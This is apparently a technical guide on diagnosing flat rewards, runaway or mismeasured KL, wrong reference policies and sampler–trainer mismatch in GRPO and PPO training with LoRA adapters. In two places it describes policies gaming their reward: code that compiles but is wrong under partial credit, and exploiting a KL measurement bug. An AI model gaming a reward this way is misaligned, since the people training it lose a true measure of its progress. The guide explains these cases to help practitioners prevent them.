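If the updated adapter weights don't reach the sampler, it keeps generating from the starting policy. The logged reward then stays flat however much the adapter changes, because the scorer receives only the starting policy's responses. With one update per batch, the ratio ρ can't be used to detect the failure if the trainer computes both of the probabilities in it.

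Training libraries have had gaps in how they load adapters and transfer weights. kfallah's *Add LoRA Loading to Async vLLM* (2025) added adapter loading to the asynchronous sampler in verl, a widely used library, only in September of that year. vLLM (2026) criticized the ad hoc weight-transfer code that each training framework had its own version of, and introduced a standard interface.

Some delay in updating the sampler is deliberate. Axolotl's *vLLM Serving for GRPO Training* shows a setting that updates the sampler every five training steps, so a short run can be nearly over after only a few updates. A simple way to check a transfer is to send the sampler the same prompt before and after, with random sampling turned off, and compare the token probabilities. Testing the saved adapter outside the training loop also helps. If it performs differently from the policy in the reward log, the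 sampler was probably using different weights. A small update can also be lost when it is merged into 4-bit weights.

### Updates that are too small

A learning rate copied from full fine-tuning is usually about ten times too low for an adapter. The reward then barely moves, and the KL rises slowly from zero. The gradient norm still looks normal because it measures the gradient before the optimiser multiplies by the learning rate. A quick test is to train for 50 steps at three and ten times the original rate; if the reward starts to rise, the original rate was too low.

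A strong KL penalty can produce a similar curve, but the KL rises at first and then levels off where the penalty balances the reward. With PPO, the penalty is easy to underestimate because it grows with response length. At TRL's default β, the same drift per token that subtracts 0.25 points from a 50-token response subtracts 2.5 points from a 500-token one, which may be more than the difference between a good and a bad answer. Plotting the score with and without the penalty shows whether the policy has really stopped improving.

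The best-known ablation of the KL penalty comes from Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*. They used GRPO to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to write fast code for graphics cards, with a verifiable reward for correctness and speed. The paper mentions no adapters, so this was presumably full fine-tuning. After long training the policy began to produce repetitive nonsense, which they tried to prevent with the penalty. The reward reached a plateau with β = 0.001 but kept rising with β = 0, and the penalty didn't make the policy more stable. Clipping the gradient norm at 0.05 and changing how the loss handles response length delayed the nonsense until about step 100.

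It is surprising that such a small penalty had any effect, since *DeepSeekMath* used one 40 times as large. With *DeepSeekMath*'s estimator, the gradient of the loss for each token is

[ −A + β(1 − q) ] × gradient of the token's log-probability,

where q is again the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. When q is below 1, the penalty contributes less than 0.001, while A is typically around 1 in size. To compete with A on a single token, q would have to be in the hundreds. The reward terms partly cancel across responses, though, and the KL terms may all pull in the same direction, so a cumulative effect is possible. But Baronio and colleagues describe one ablation run at this setting, and reinforcement learning curves vary a lot between seeds.

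The result supports testing a lower β when the reward is flat, but only weakly supports removing the penalty altogether, especially when the reward is learned. In Rottman and colleagues' adapter runs, a β of 0.05 hardly affected accuracy.

### Groups in which every reward is equal

When all eight responses to a prompt earn the same reward, each GRPO advantage is 0 divided by a standard deviation of 0. Training code adds a small constant to the divisor, so the advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

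If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, K independent responses all get the same reward with probability pᴷ + (1 − p)ᴷ, which may be higher than people expect.

| Chance of solving the prompt | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% or 90% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 1% or 99% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

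Swift, another training library, logs the share of samples in groups whose rewards are all equal, as TRL does. According to *Training Metrics* in the documentation of verl-omni, a library for training image generators, a share that stays above 0.5 suggests that the reward has saturated or the prompts have the wrong difficulty. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, a share of 0.5 corresponds to prompts that the policy solves about 8% or 92% of the time. The average spread of rewards within groups usually falls before the share gets this high, so it gives an earlier warning. It also falls in a successful run, as the policy approaches a perfect score, so it has to be read together with the reward.

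The best test is to sample from the starting policy before training, for instance 32 responses to each of 200 prompts. Prompts that the policy always or never solves can then be removed. Larger groups help with the hard prompts that remain, as the table shows. The selection has to be repeated as the policy improves, because prompts that were the right difficulty become too easy.

Baronio and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on easy tasks, and it soon stopped improving. Their 7-billion-parameter model almost never wrote correct code and failed to learn. In response, they switched to a 32-billion-parameter model and used tasks of mixed difficulty. Because they made both changes at once, it isn't clear how much each one helped.

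The larger model also plateaued within 50 steps when it had only one attempt per task. Many of its programs scored zero because of a syntax error, though they were otherwise close to working. Letting the policy see the error and try again, up to four times, made the reward climb steadily. Partial credit for code that merely compiled worked badly because the policy learned to write code that compiled but was wrong.

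### Responses that hit the length limit

A checker usually finds no answer in a response that is cut off at the length limit, so it gives a score of zero even if the reasoning was sound. If every response in a group is cut off, the prompt looks impossible. A high share of truncated responses is a sign of this problem, and Swift logs that share as "completions/clipped_ratio". Regenerating some of the failed responses with twice the limit shows how many would have been right.

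When truncation is the problem, trainers can raise the token limit or leave truncated responses out of the loss. Baronio and colleagues raised their limit from 16,000 to 22,000 tokens at step 30, as responses grew longer. A length penalty is riskier. In one of their trials, on a 14-billion-parameter model, it made the policy stop writing out its reasoning within 10 steps, and the reward collapsed.

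A tight limit on response length doesn't always matter. *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2026) trained LoRA adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, using GRPO with verifiable rewards and a limit of 3,584 tokens per response. When the limit was 10,000 tokens, average response length still peaked at about 4,000, and the best score was 50.6% instead of 49.5%, a difference well within the noise.

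### Reward models that barely separate responses

A learned reward model rarely gives eight responses the same score, so the share of groups with equal scores will stay near zero even when the scores carry no useful information. Suppose two responses score 1.38 and the other six score 1.37. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if a checker had marked two right and six wrong. If the 0.01 difference is noise, the policy receives full-sized updates in random directions, and the reward doesn't rise even though the gradient norm looks normal.

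Logging the spread of rewards in each group before dividing by the standard deviation shows whether the differences are tiny. A person can also compare about a hundred pairs of the policy's own responses and count how often the reward model agrees. Agreement close to 50% means that the reward model can't rank these responses, even if it was accurate on its original test set. The remedy is to train it on comparisons of the policy's recent responses. Hugging Face's documentation cautions about dividing by the standard deviation. Turning the division off at least avoids magnifying tiny differences, although Adam will partly undo this if all groups have a small spread.

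### When capacity or ability runs out

If the adapter is training, the updates are large enough and the rewards vary, the adapter or the base model may be limiting the reward. A rank sweep can distinguish the two if only the rank changes. That means keeping alpha fixed under the usual α/r scaling, so that the first updates are equally large at every rank, and trying two or three learning rates. Ranks 4, 16 and 64 are enough for most purposes. At ranks of 128 and above, a run may instead fail for the reasons that cause rank collapse.

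| Cause of the flat reward | Higher rank | Higher learning rate | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter frozen, or missing from the sampler | No change | No change | Same output with and without the adapter |
| Updates too small | Little change | Reward rises | KL stays near zero |
| No usable signal | Little change | No lasting gain | Equal rewards, or a spread no larger than noise |
| Adapter too small | Plateau rises | Little change once tuned | Full fine-tuning does better |
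| Base model at its limit | Little change | Little change once tuned | Full fine-tuning stops at the same level |

A low-rank run that is still improving when it ends, like the slow ones kalomaze reported, is not evidence of a limit, because what matters here is how high the reward plateaus, not how fast it rises. The gap between ranks 16 and 64 also varied by task in those experiments, so a rank sweep on one task is a poor guide to another.

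Wang and colleagues' own sweep shows that the results can be hard to interpret. They kept alpha at four times the rank, which under Adam makes the first updates 16 times as large at rank 64 as at rank 4. The best scores were 47.7% at rank 4, 47.9% at rank 8, 48.9% at rank 16, 48.5% at rank 32 and 47.0% at rank 64. Within the rank-32 run alone, the score rose from 44.7% at step 50 to 48.5% at step 100, then fell to 45.1% at step 150. Differences of one or two points between ranks therefore mean very little, as does the difference of less than one point they found across a tenfold range of learning rates.

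If the base model is the limit, the options are a stronger base model, supervised training on worked solutions, or easier problems that lead up to the hard ones. A larger adapter won't help if the policy never samples a correct answer to reinforce.

### Where the best checkpoint lies

The policy may still be changing after the reward stops rising. Wang and colleagues used six benchmarks to test checkpoints throughout their five main runs, all with rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices. The untrained model averaged 41.2% on these benchmarks.

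| Training data | Best checkpoint, share of an epoch | Best score | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 19% | 48.4% | 44.2% |
| Open-RS1 | 34% | 48.6% | 43.4% |
| Open-RS2 | 51% | 50.6% | 44.7% |
| STILL-3 | 53% | 48.2% | 44.1% |
| Open-RS3 | 57% | 49.5% | 45.3% |

Part of this pattern comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores. Three of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems each. In the Open-RS2 run, the 17 checkpoints averaged 46.0% with no clear trend, and the score fell from its peak of 50.6% to 43.1% within 50 steps. A repeat of that run, stopped at the same step as the original peak, would probably score closer to 46%.

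The decline in the DeepScaleR run looks real. Wang and colleagues retested that run, averaging ten attempts at each of the small competitions and adding a seventh benchmark. On this better test, the untrained model scored 45.8%, and the trained model scored 48.3% at step 1,000, 36.5% at step 2,500 and 44.4% at step 5,000. The best checkpoint had therefore gained 2.5 points, compared with 7.2 when measured with single attempts, and a full epoch of training left the model slightly worse than before training.

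Wang and colleagues found that the best checkpoints tended to come just before or around a turning point at which the format reward became unstable and responses stopped getting longer. The accuracy reward had no matching turning point. They suggest that the adapter quickly learns the format of good reasoning, and that optimizing format further doesn't help. Their run rewarded only for format complicates this explanation, because it had no turning point and reached 50.6% at step 850, higher than the 49.5% of the run rewarded for both format and accuracy.

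The experiments didn't include checkpoints from matching full fine-tuning runs, so the results can't show that adapters peak earlier. They do show that the last checkpoint is a poor default. Saving a checkpoint every 50 to 100 steps uses little disk space, since each contains only the adapter. Choosing among them requires a set of problems separate from the final test, so that the choice doesn't inflate the test score, and several attempts at each problem.

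## KL divergence that runs away or is measured wrongly

It's worth checking that a strange KL curve was measured correctly before lowering the learning rate in response. A wrong KL value also harms training, because the trainer feeds it into the reward or the loss and the policy ends up optimising the error.

### Negative readings

The true KL divergence between two distributions is never negative. If q is the reference model's probability for a response divided by the policy's, the KL is the average of −log q over the policy's responses. By Jensen's inequality, that is at least −log of the average of q, which can't be negative because the average of q can't exceed 1.

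The trainer can't average over every possible response, so it estimates the KL from the ones the policy sampled. Any token that is less probable under the policy than under the reference contributes a negative number, and in a small batch these can outweigh the rest. Suppose that early in a run the gap in log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.02 per token. The true KL is then about half the variance, or 0.0002 per token. An average over 10,000 independent tokens also has a standard error of 0.0002, so a slightly negative estimate at step 3 is noise.

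If large negative KL readings are common, the responses didn't come from the distribution that the trainer is evaluating. When the policy samples a response, the probability that log π − log π_ref for the whole response falls below −c is at most e^(−c), because all such responses have π < e^(−c)·π_ref and their π_ref values sum to at most 1. A reading below −10 should therefore occur less than once in 22,000 responses.

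The usual cause is a generation setting. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* describes two such settings, a minimum response length and top-k sampling, which allows only the k most likely tokens. Both change which tokens the policy can produce, but the trainer still computes log-probabilities from the unrestricted distribution.

Take the minimum length first. Suppose the policy gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.99 where the reference gives it 0.10, and that they agree about the relative odds of everything else. The true KL at that position is

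0.99·log(0.99/0.10) + 0.01·log(0.01/0.90) = +2.22.

But the generator forbids the end-of-text token until the minimum length, so every sampled token is one of the others, and each contributes log(0.01/0.90) = −4.50. Over 20 tokens the estimate comes to −90. With r = 1 and β = 0.05, the penalised reward is

r − β·KL = 1 − 0.05 × (−90) = 5.5.

The policy earns 4.5 points for assigning high probability to the end-of-sequence token, whatever text it generates. Top-k sampling allows a similar exploit. If the 50 permitted tokens hold 90% of the reference's probability but only 30% of the policy's, each sampled token contributes about log(1/3) = −1.10 to the KL estimate. The policy can therefore increase its reward by spreading probability over thousands of tokens that top-k sampling never picks. Sampling from that policy without top-k would produce nonsense.

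Hugging Face warns that exploiting such a bug can be much easier than learning the real reward. To prevent this in PPO, it recommends plain sampling, with top-k off, top-p at 1.0 and no minimum length. TRL's GRPO trainer samples this way by default, though Hugging Face notes that anything passed through "generation_kwargs" overrides those defaults.

With GRPO, the same mistake shows up as a positive KL, because the KL estimate, q − log q − 1, can't go below zero. In the minimum-length example, q is 90 for each sampled token, so the estimate is +84.5 instead of −4.50. A sudden, huge positive KL in a GRPO log is therefore another reason to check the generation settings.

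In the forum thread *Unstable PPO training*, a user describes training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO, without specifying whether they used an adapter. The learned reward came from a model that judges whether a paragraph answers a question, with its final sigmoid removed so that scores had no upper limit. TRL reported a KL of −5529.82 and an average probability ratio of about 2.4 × 10¹⁵, when the threshold for skipping a batch was 10. Then the numbers became undefined and generation crashed.

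The KL of −5529 probably came from the generation settings, padding tokens counted as text, or an earlier numerical failure, since the bound above rules out chance. One fix the user tried, setting a minimum output length, can itself make the KL negative. The user wrote that a lower learning rate "just delays the inevitable", as we'd expect if the measurement were at fault.

### The wrong reference policy

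Adapters add a fault that full fine-tuning with a separate reference model doesn't have. If reinforcement learning continues training the adapter from the supervised stage, switching that adapter off to get the reference model gives the base model, which hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. The KL penalty then pulls the policy back towards the base model.

Suppose supervised training raised the log-probability of the policy's own responses by 0.1 per token. A 200-token response then starts with a KL of 20 from the base model, which removes a full point of reward at β = 0.05. A penalty that is the same for every response cancels when the trainer computes advantages, but differences between responses remain. A response with a KL of 15 loses half a point less than one with a KL of 25 because it is closer to what the base model would have written. This could reward the habits that supervised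 training removed, such as continuing after the answer.

If KL is measured correctly, it should be about zero before the first update. TRL's GRPO trainer logs every 10 steps by default, so the first point on the chart is an average over ten updates and can hide a wrong starting value. Logging every step fixes that. In runs with β at zero, changing it to a tiny value such as 0.000001 turns on the KL measurement with practically no penalty. With one update per batch, the GRPO loss is roughly β times the KL, so a first loss clearly above zero is also a warning.

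KL is zero whenever the policy and the reference agree, even if the supervised adapter is missing from both, so it helps to read the first KL together with the first reward.

| First KL | First reward | Likely state of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Same as the supervised checkpoint | Correct |
| Zero | Clearly worse | Supervised adapter missing from policy and reference |
| Well above zero | Same as the supervised checkpoint | Reference is the raw base model |
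| Well above zero | Clearly worse | Supervised adapter missing from the policy only |
| Slightly above zero, changes when repeated | Same as the supervised checkpoint | Dropout is active |

There are two ways to repair a wrong reference. One is to merge the supervised adapter into the base weights and train a new adapter on top, so that switching off the new adapter gives the supervised model. This requires storing another full-size model, and merging into 4-bit weights adds rounding errors. The other is to keep a frozen copy of the supervised adapter and switch to it whenever the trainer needs reference probabilities. This is better for most QLoRA runs because the copy takes tens of megabytes and the base model stays unchanged.

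TRL has changed how it handles this. *Clean up model preparation* (qgallouedec, 2025), pull request 4577, which TRL merged in December 2025, moved an existing merging step from a helper function into the trainers' set-up code. If someone passed in a model with an adapter and settings for a new one, TRL merged the old adapter automatically. That produces the right reference, although the pull request was meant to tidy the code and its discussion doesn't mention the reference policy.

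An April 2026 copy of Hugging Face's GRPO trainer source code, *grpo_trainer.py*, is stricter and rejects the same combination. Its error message includes instructions to merge the old adapter, save the result and start from that. If the user passes in a model with an adapter and no new settings, and β isn't zero, the trainer copies the adapter's weights into a second adapter called "ref" and uses it as the reference. Continuing to train a supervised adapter is therefore safe in this version.

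The code copies only the adapter named "default", so a run that stacks several adapters still needs the step-zero test. In QLoRA runs, the code converts the trainable adapter weights to 16 bits after making the copy. If the frozen copy stays at higher precision, the first KL will be tiny but not exactly zero. The trainer can move the reference along with the policy during full fine-tuning, but not during an adapter run.

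### Adapter dropout

Dropout randomly zeroes some of a layer's inputs during training to discourage overfitting. In a LoRA adapter, it applies only to the input of the A matrix, while the frozen weights still receive the full input. A Hugging Face example of PPO with adapters sets dropout to 0.05, so anyone who copies the example has it on.

Dropout changes the log-probabilities between two passes over the same text because each pass drops different inputs. Hugging Face recommends disabling dropout when training with a reference model for this reason, but the setting that does so, "disable_dropout", is off by default in the GRPO trainer.

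A new adapter passes the step-zero test even with dropout on, because B starts at zero and dropout adds noise only as B grows. An adapter from the supervised stage already has a nonzero B, so its output is noisy from the first step.

Dropout probably has only a modest effect on the measured KL. If it adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each token's log-probability, GRPO's KL estimate rises by about 0.05²/2 = 0.00125 per token, or 0.6 over a 500-token response. If the reference adapter also has dropout, the error is about twice that. An error of this size can hide the early drift of a healthy run but is too small to make the KL run away.

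Dropout can also disturb the ratio ρ. When vLLM generates the text, TRL computes the old probabilities in a separate pass. If dropout is active in both that pass and the training pass, ρ differs from 1 and the clip fraction rises before the policy has changed. Setting the adapter's dropout to zero avoids these problems, and dropout is little needed against overfitting when reinforcement learning uses fresh samples.

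### Three estimators

Libraries estimate the KL in three ways, usually called k1, k2 and k3. From here on q is the ratio for a single token, the reference's probability divided by the policy's:

k1 = −log q, k2 = ½(log q)², k3 = q − 1 − log q.

k1 and k3 both give the true KL when averaged over the policy's own samples. k1 is noisier and can be negative. k2 is never negative, but its average matches the KL only when the two policies are close.

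A KL estimator can be correct on average and still be unsafe to train on, because training uses the gradient, which depends on whether the trainer puts the estimate in the reward or the loss. If the trainer subtracts it from the reward, it becomes part of the score that the policy is trained to maximize. If the trainer adds it to the loss, the software differentiates the formula but leaves out how changing the policy changes which tokens it samples.

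For a single token, the correct gradient of the KL is the average of −log q times the gradient of log π, where the weight −log q is k1. Differentiating k3 gives a weight of 1 − q instead.

| Policy's probability | Reference's probability | k1 (correct weight) | k2 | k3 | Weight from k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 4.61 | 10.60 | 3.62 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
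| 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | −4.61 | 10.60 | 94.39 | −99.00 |

A positive weight lowers the token's probability and a negative one raises it. The correct weight and the k3 weight are almost equal when the policy is near the reference, but not when it is far away. When the policy has pushed up a token that is very unlikely under the reference, as a runaway policy usually does, the correct weight keeps growing, but the k3 weight never exceeds 1. If the policy samples a token that it has nearly abandoned, the k3 weight is a very large negative number, which pushes the token's probability back up very strongly.

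*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient of k3 in the loss is, on average, that of the forward KL, the divergence from the reference to the policy, taken token by token on text that the policy generated. The forward KL is large when the policy no longer generates some of the text that the reference would. A GRPO run logs the reverse KL, which is large when the policy generates text that the reference wouldn't, so the chart doesn't show the divergence that the loss restrains.

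They then tested k1 and k3 in both positions on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a verifiable reward on MATH problems. β ranged from 0.05 to 1, and each batch was sampled from the current policy. They don't mention adapters, so they presumably trained all the weights.

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
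| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | Stable |

Using k1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty on average, because every token gets the same weight of 1. With k3 in the reward, the error term is the forward KL with its sign reversed, so the penalty partly rewards the policy for moving away from what the reference would write.

Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college science questions. For Llama it was 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on science. Shah and colleagues conclude that k1 in the reward should be the default.

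I would be a little unsure of that conclusion if it rested on the scores alone, because the same β doesn't restrain the policy equally in the two positions. Lower values of β did better in both, so k3 in the loss may have scored worse partly because it restrained the policy more. Shah and colleagues checked the forward KL and the entropy of the trained policies and say that neither explains the gap.

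For GRPO, TRL has an option, "use_bias_correction_kl", that multiplies k3 by the ratio ρ, and Shah and colleagues note that weighting of this kind corrects the gradient for each token. The algebra is short. With ρ equal to 1, differentiating through ρ adds k3 itself to the weight, and

(q − 1 − log q) + (1 − q) = −log q.

The option is off by default. Placing k2 in the loss gives the same weight, although Shah and colleagues did not test k2. Unlike k1 in the reward, neither method accounts for how one token affects drift later in the response.

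### When the policy really is running away

If the generation settings, reference model and dropout are correct, a steep KL curve means that the policy is moving away from the reference. The acceptable KL depends on whether it is a total per response or an average per token. Hugging Face suggests keeping the KL between 0 and 10, which seems to mean the total for a response. With the 32-token limit in its sample settings, a total of 10 allows about 0.31 per token, but over a 1,000-token response it allows only 0.01. TRL's GRPO trainer logs an average per token, so a reading of 10 there would be far too high.

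The shape of the KL curve is more informative. KL grows with the square of the distance the policy has moved, so it rises with the square of the number of steps if the policy moves steadily in one direction, and in proportion to the number of steps if it wanders at random. With an adapter, the curve can steepen further even when nothing is wrong, because the same learning rate has more effect as the adapter's B matrix grows. A sudden jump, or a steep rise while the reward stays flat or falls, is more worrying than a smooth climb.

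A learning rate that is too high is the first thing to suspect. Rates of 0.0001 or 0.0002 are common in supervised adapter training, ten to twenty times the 0.00001 used for the adapter in the SmolLM3 replication.

Repeated updates on the same samples are another cause. PPO's clip is meant to limit how far the policy moves on one batch, but that limit is relative to the policy that generated the batch, not to the reference. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can grow by a factor of about 1.2 per batch, which compounds to about 80 million over 100 batches (1.2¹⁰⁰). The KL penalty therefore has to limit the total drift from the reference.

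The clip also doesn't limit updates for tokens that have a negative advantage and whose probability has already risen. The formula takes the smaller of ρA and 1.2A, which is ρA, so a token with ρ = 50 contributes a gradient about 50 times as large as one with ρ = 1. TRL's "delta" setting caps this, and another setting drops whole responses that have a negative advantage and come from a policy too different from the current one. Both are off by default.

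### Training without a penalty

TRL's default of β = 0 drew scepticism at first. When ingambe (2025) opened a pull request for training without the KL term, a maintainer asked for evidence that this could give good results. ingambe tested it on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a program that rewarded responses close to 20 characters long. Because that reward depended only on length, it couldn't show whether the model's language had deteriorated. Better evidence came later, from the studies of reasoning models that the documentation now cites.

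Shah and colleagues found that training without a KL penalty was stable when each batch came from the current policy, and on a task of predicting what code does, it gave the best results of any setting they tried. They then let generation run ahead of training, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, so that the samples came from policies several updates old. With these older samples, Qwen3-4B, learning arithmetic puzzles with a verifiable reward, became unstable without a penalty. A β of only 0.005 kept it stable, with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B behaved the same way on MATH at level 10.

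These runs presumably trained all the weights. Adapters may tolerate more KL divergence, as Rottman and colleagues' Gemma runs suggest, but the shared learning rate in those runs makes the comparison hard to interpret.

Leaving β at zero is reasonable when a checker assigns the reward and every batch is fresh. A small penalty is a precaution with little downside when samples are old, and numerical differences between the generating and training software can make even new samples behave like old ones. The case for a penalty is stronger when the reward is learned.

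### Slowing the drift

Lowering the learning rate is the simplest response. Halving it roughly halves how far the policy moves in a given number of steps, which cuts the KL to a quarter and the gain in reward to about half. After twice as many steps the policy may end up in much the same place, so a lower rate mainly prevents overshooting. It doesn't lower the KL needed to reach a given reward, and the run takes longer.

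A higher β addresses the distance directly, but the right value is hard to guess in advance. An adaptive penalty adjusts it during training. The usual rule multiplies β after each batch by

1 + e·n/h, where e = KL/target − 1, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2.

Here n is the number of responses in the batch and h is a horizon that sets how quickly β reacts. With 256 responses and a horizon of 10,000, β can change by at most 0.5% per batch and needs about 136 batches to double. That is fast enough to correct slow drift, but if the policy collapses within 20 updates, β will have risen by only about a tenth. With a shorter horizon, β reacts faster, but β and the KL can oscillate.

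An adaptive penalty also magnifies measurement errors. If the reference is the raw base model and the KL starts at 20 against a target of 6, the rule keeps raising β until the policy has moved back towards the base model. A target set for the whole response allows less KL per token as responses get longer. Hugging Face lists only a fixed β for GRPO, so TRL users have to write the adjustment themselves.

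Gradient clipping protects against single bad batches. TRL's GRPO trainer clips the gradient norm at 1.0 by default, roughly ten times the norms in the forum thread about zero loss, so the limit may never take effect in an adapter run. A limit of two or three times the run's typical norm would catch real spikes. A much lower limit has less effect than it seems to, because Adam undoes any reduction that applies equally to every step. Clipping can't stop a steady drift from gradients of normal size.

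Once the text has degenerated, rolling back is usually better than waiting for the KL penalty to repair it. Training resumes from a checkpoint saved before the KL rose sharply, with a lower learning rate, a higher β or fewer updates per batch. This discards the steps since the checkpoint, and resuming with the same settings may reproduce the failure.

If someone loads a half-trained adapter checkpoint and passes it to Hugging Face's TRL as a new model, TRL copies that adapter as the reference. The KL then restarts at zero, and the penalty no longer counts the drift from before the checkpoint. Building the trainer from the original supervised adapter and then resuming from the checkpoint should avoid this.

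## Quantised weights, merged adapters and mismatch between sampler and trainer

A policy-gradient update assumes that the responses in a batch came from the policy it updates. Generating text with a separate engine breaks this assumption slightly, because the engine and the trainer can give the same token different probabilities even when their weights are identical.

One cause is floating-point rounding. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The engine and the trainer add numbers in different orders because they use different GPU routines (kernels) and batch sizes. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on an open-source system for large training runs, describes two further causes. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, a rounding difference can send a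 token to a different sub-network. In multi-turn conversations, software may convert the policy's tokens to text and then back into different tokens, so the trainer scores a sequence that the policy never sampled.

With full 16-bit weights on both sides, these gaps are usually small. Adapters and quantised weights provide several ways to make them much larger.

### The importance weight

Suppose that at some point in a response the sampler gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the trainer gives each of them 0.5. If both tokens have the same advantage A, the update should favour neither. But the sampler picks the first one more often, and the average gradient on that token's logit (its score before the softmax) is

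A × (p_sampler − p_trainer) = A × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.1A.

The policy changes even though the reward does not favour either token. The next synchronisation copies the change to the sampler, but the mismatch between sampler and trainer remains, so the policy can shift in the same direction at every step.

The usual remedy is to multiply each token's contribution to the gradient by an importance weight,

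w = p_trainer / p_sampler.

Here the weights are 0.83 and 1.25. The first token now counts for 0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5 and the second for 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5, so the push disappears.

This weight is easy to confuse with the ratio ρ in PPO and GRPO. If the trainer computes both probabilities in ρ, the ratio doesn't measure the mismatch. Detecting the mismatch requires the probabilities that the sampler recorded as it generated the text.

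A very large weight lets one token dominate an update. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.01 and the trainer gives it 0.05, its weight w is 5. Truncated importance sampling caps the weight, commonly at 2, which adds some bias but reduces noise. RadixArk's software, Miles, limits w to between 0 and 2 by default, so the token in this example would get a weight of 2. Miles also has a "clip-or-pop" option that drops any token whose weight falls outside the range, including this one.

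### How small errors multiply

An importance weight on a single token corrects the choice of that token given the text before it, but not the chance of reaching that text, which depends on the product of all the earlier weights. If the trainer's probability is 1% lower than the sampler's at every token, the product after 1,000 tokens is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Random 1% errors in either direction mostly cancel, and the product typically stays between about 0.7 and 1.4.

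*EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) measured the gap between the sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities in real runs with adapters. Its average size was 0.0055 per token when both used 16 bits, and 0.0272 when the sampler used 8 bits and the trainer 16. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the product of the per-token probability ratios over a 2,048-token response, the longest allowed in those runs, would typically be off by a factor of 1.4 in the first case and 4.7 in the second. A few responses would dominate the batch if whole responses were weighted by these products, which is a good reason to weight tokens separately despite the bias this introduces.

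### A 4-bit trainer beside a more precise engine

QLoRA makes a large mismatch easy to create. Generating text from NF4 weights is slow, and *QeRL* (Huang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that whole training steps with QLoRA ran at 0.7 to 0.9 times the speed of 16-bit LoRA. To avoid the slowdown, a team might load the original 16-bit checkpoint into the engine and send it the adapter after each update, but then the sampler and the trainer have different base models.

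Huang and colleagues found that, before any training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76.3% on GSM8K with 16-bit weights and 70.5% with NF4 weights. An adapter trained on the NF4 weights also partly learns to compensate for rounding errors that the 16-bit weights don't have.

For 8-bit weights, Tran and Yu measured where the mismatch comes from. They write it approximately as a sum of three terms,

log p_sampler − log p_trainer ≈ δ_W + δ_A + δ_K,

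for rounding the weights, rounding the activations (the inputs to each layer) and using different kernels. They then measured the KL divergence from the sampler to the trainer, which is separate from the reference KL, on five adapters for a 9-billion-parameter model. An 8-bit sampler beside a 16-bit trainer had 12 to 21 times the KL of a pair that used 16 bits throughout. Giving the trainer the sampler's 8-bit weights reduced this to between 6 and 14 times. Leaving the activations in 16 bits as well brought it down to between 1.0 and 1.4 times, so the kernels contributed little.

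Four-bit rounding is much coarser, so the weight term should be larger still in a QLoRA run with a 16-bit engine. Importance weights can compensate for some of the mismatch, but more tokens will hit the cap as the difference between the two models grows. Using the same 4-bit base in the engine and the trainer removes the weight term. According to Tran and Yu, the training library Unsloth does this by sharing one copy between them.

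As a general rule, RadixArk allows the sampler and trainer to use the same number format, or a quantised sampler to be used with a 16-bit trainer. A 4-bit trainer with a 16-bit sampler fits neither arrangement.

### When a merged update rounds away

An engine that keeps the adapter separate does extra work at every layer. Merging BA into the base weights avoids this, but the merged weights have to fit the engine's storage format.

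The usual 16-bit format, bfloat16 (bf16), keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 1/64 and 1/32, its values are 1/8192 apart, or about 0.00012. If merging an adapter adds 0.00003 to a stored weight of 0.020020, the sum of 0.020050 rounds back to 0.020020 and the change is lost. If the adapter adds 0.00007, the sum rounds up to the next value, 0.020142, so the weight changes by 0.00012. Values closer to zero are more finely spaced, so the same update may survive in a smaller weight.

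Changes this small are normal in reinforcement learning. For a rank-16 adapter with an alpha of 32, a learning rate of 0.00001 and 4096 inputs, a rough calculation shows that one early Adam step changes a typical merged weight by about 0.000001, so it takes around 50 steps in the same direction to cross half the gap. Code that merges the whole adapter into the original weights each time will eventually pick up the change, but code that adds only the latest step to already rounded weights may lose every step.

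Merging into 4-bit weights can lose much larger updates than merging into bf16. In an NF4 block whose largest weight is 0.05, the levels on either side of 0.02 are about 0.017 and 0.022. A weight on one of these levels has to change by roughly 0.0025 to round to the other, more than 80 times the 0.00003 in the bf16 example. Tran and Yu warn that this kind of merge can erase a small fine-tune entirely.

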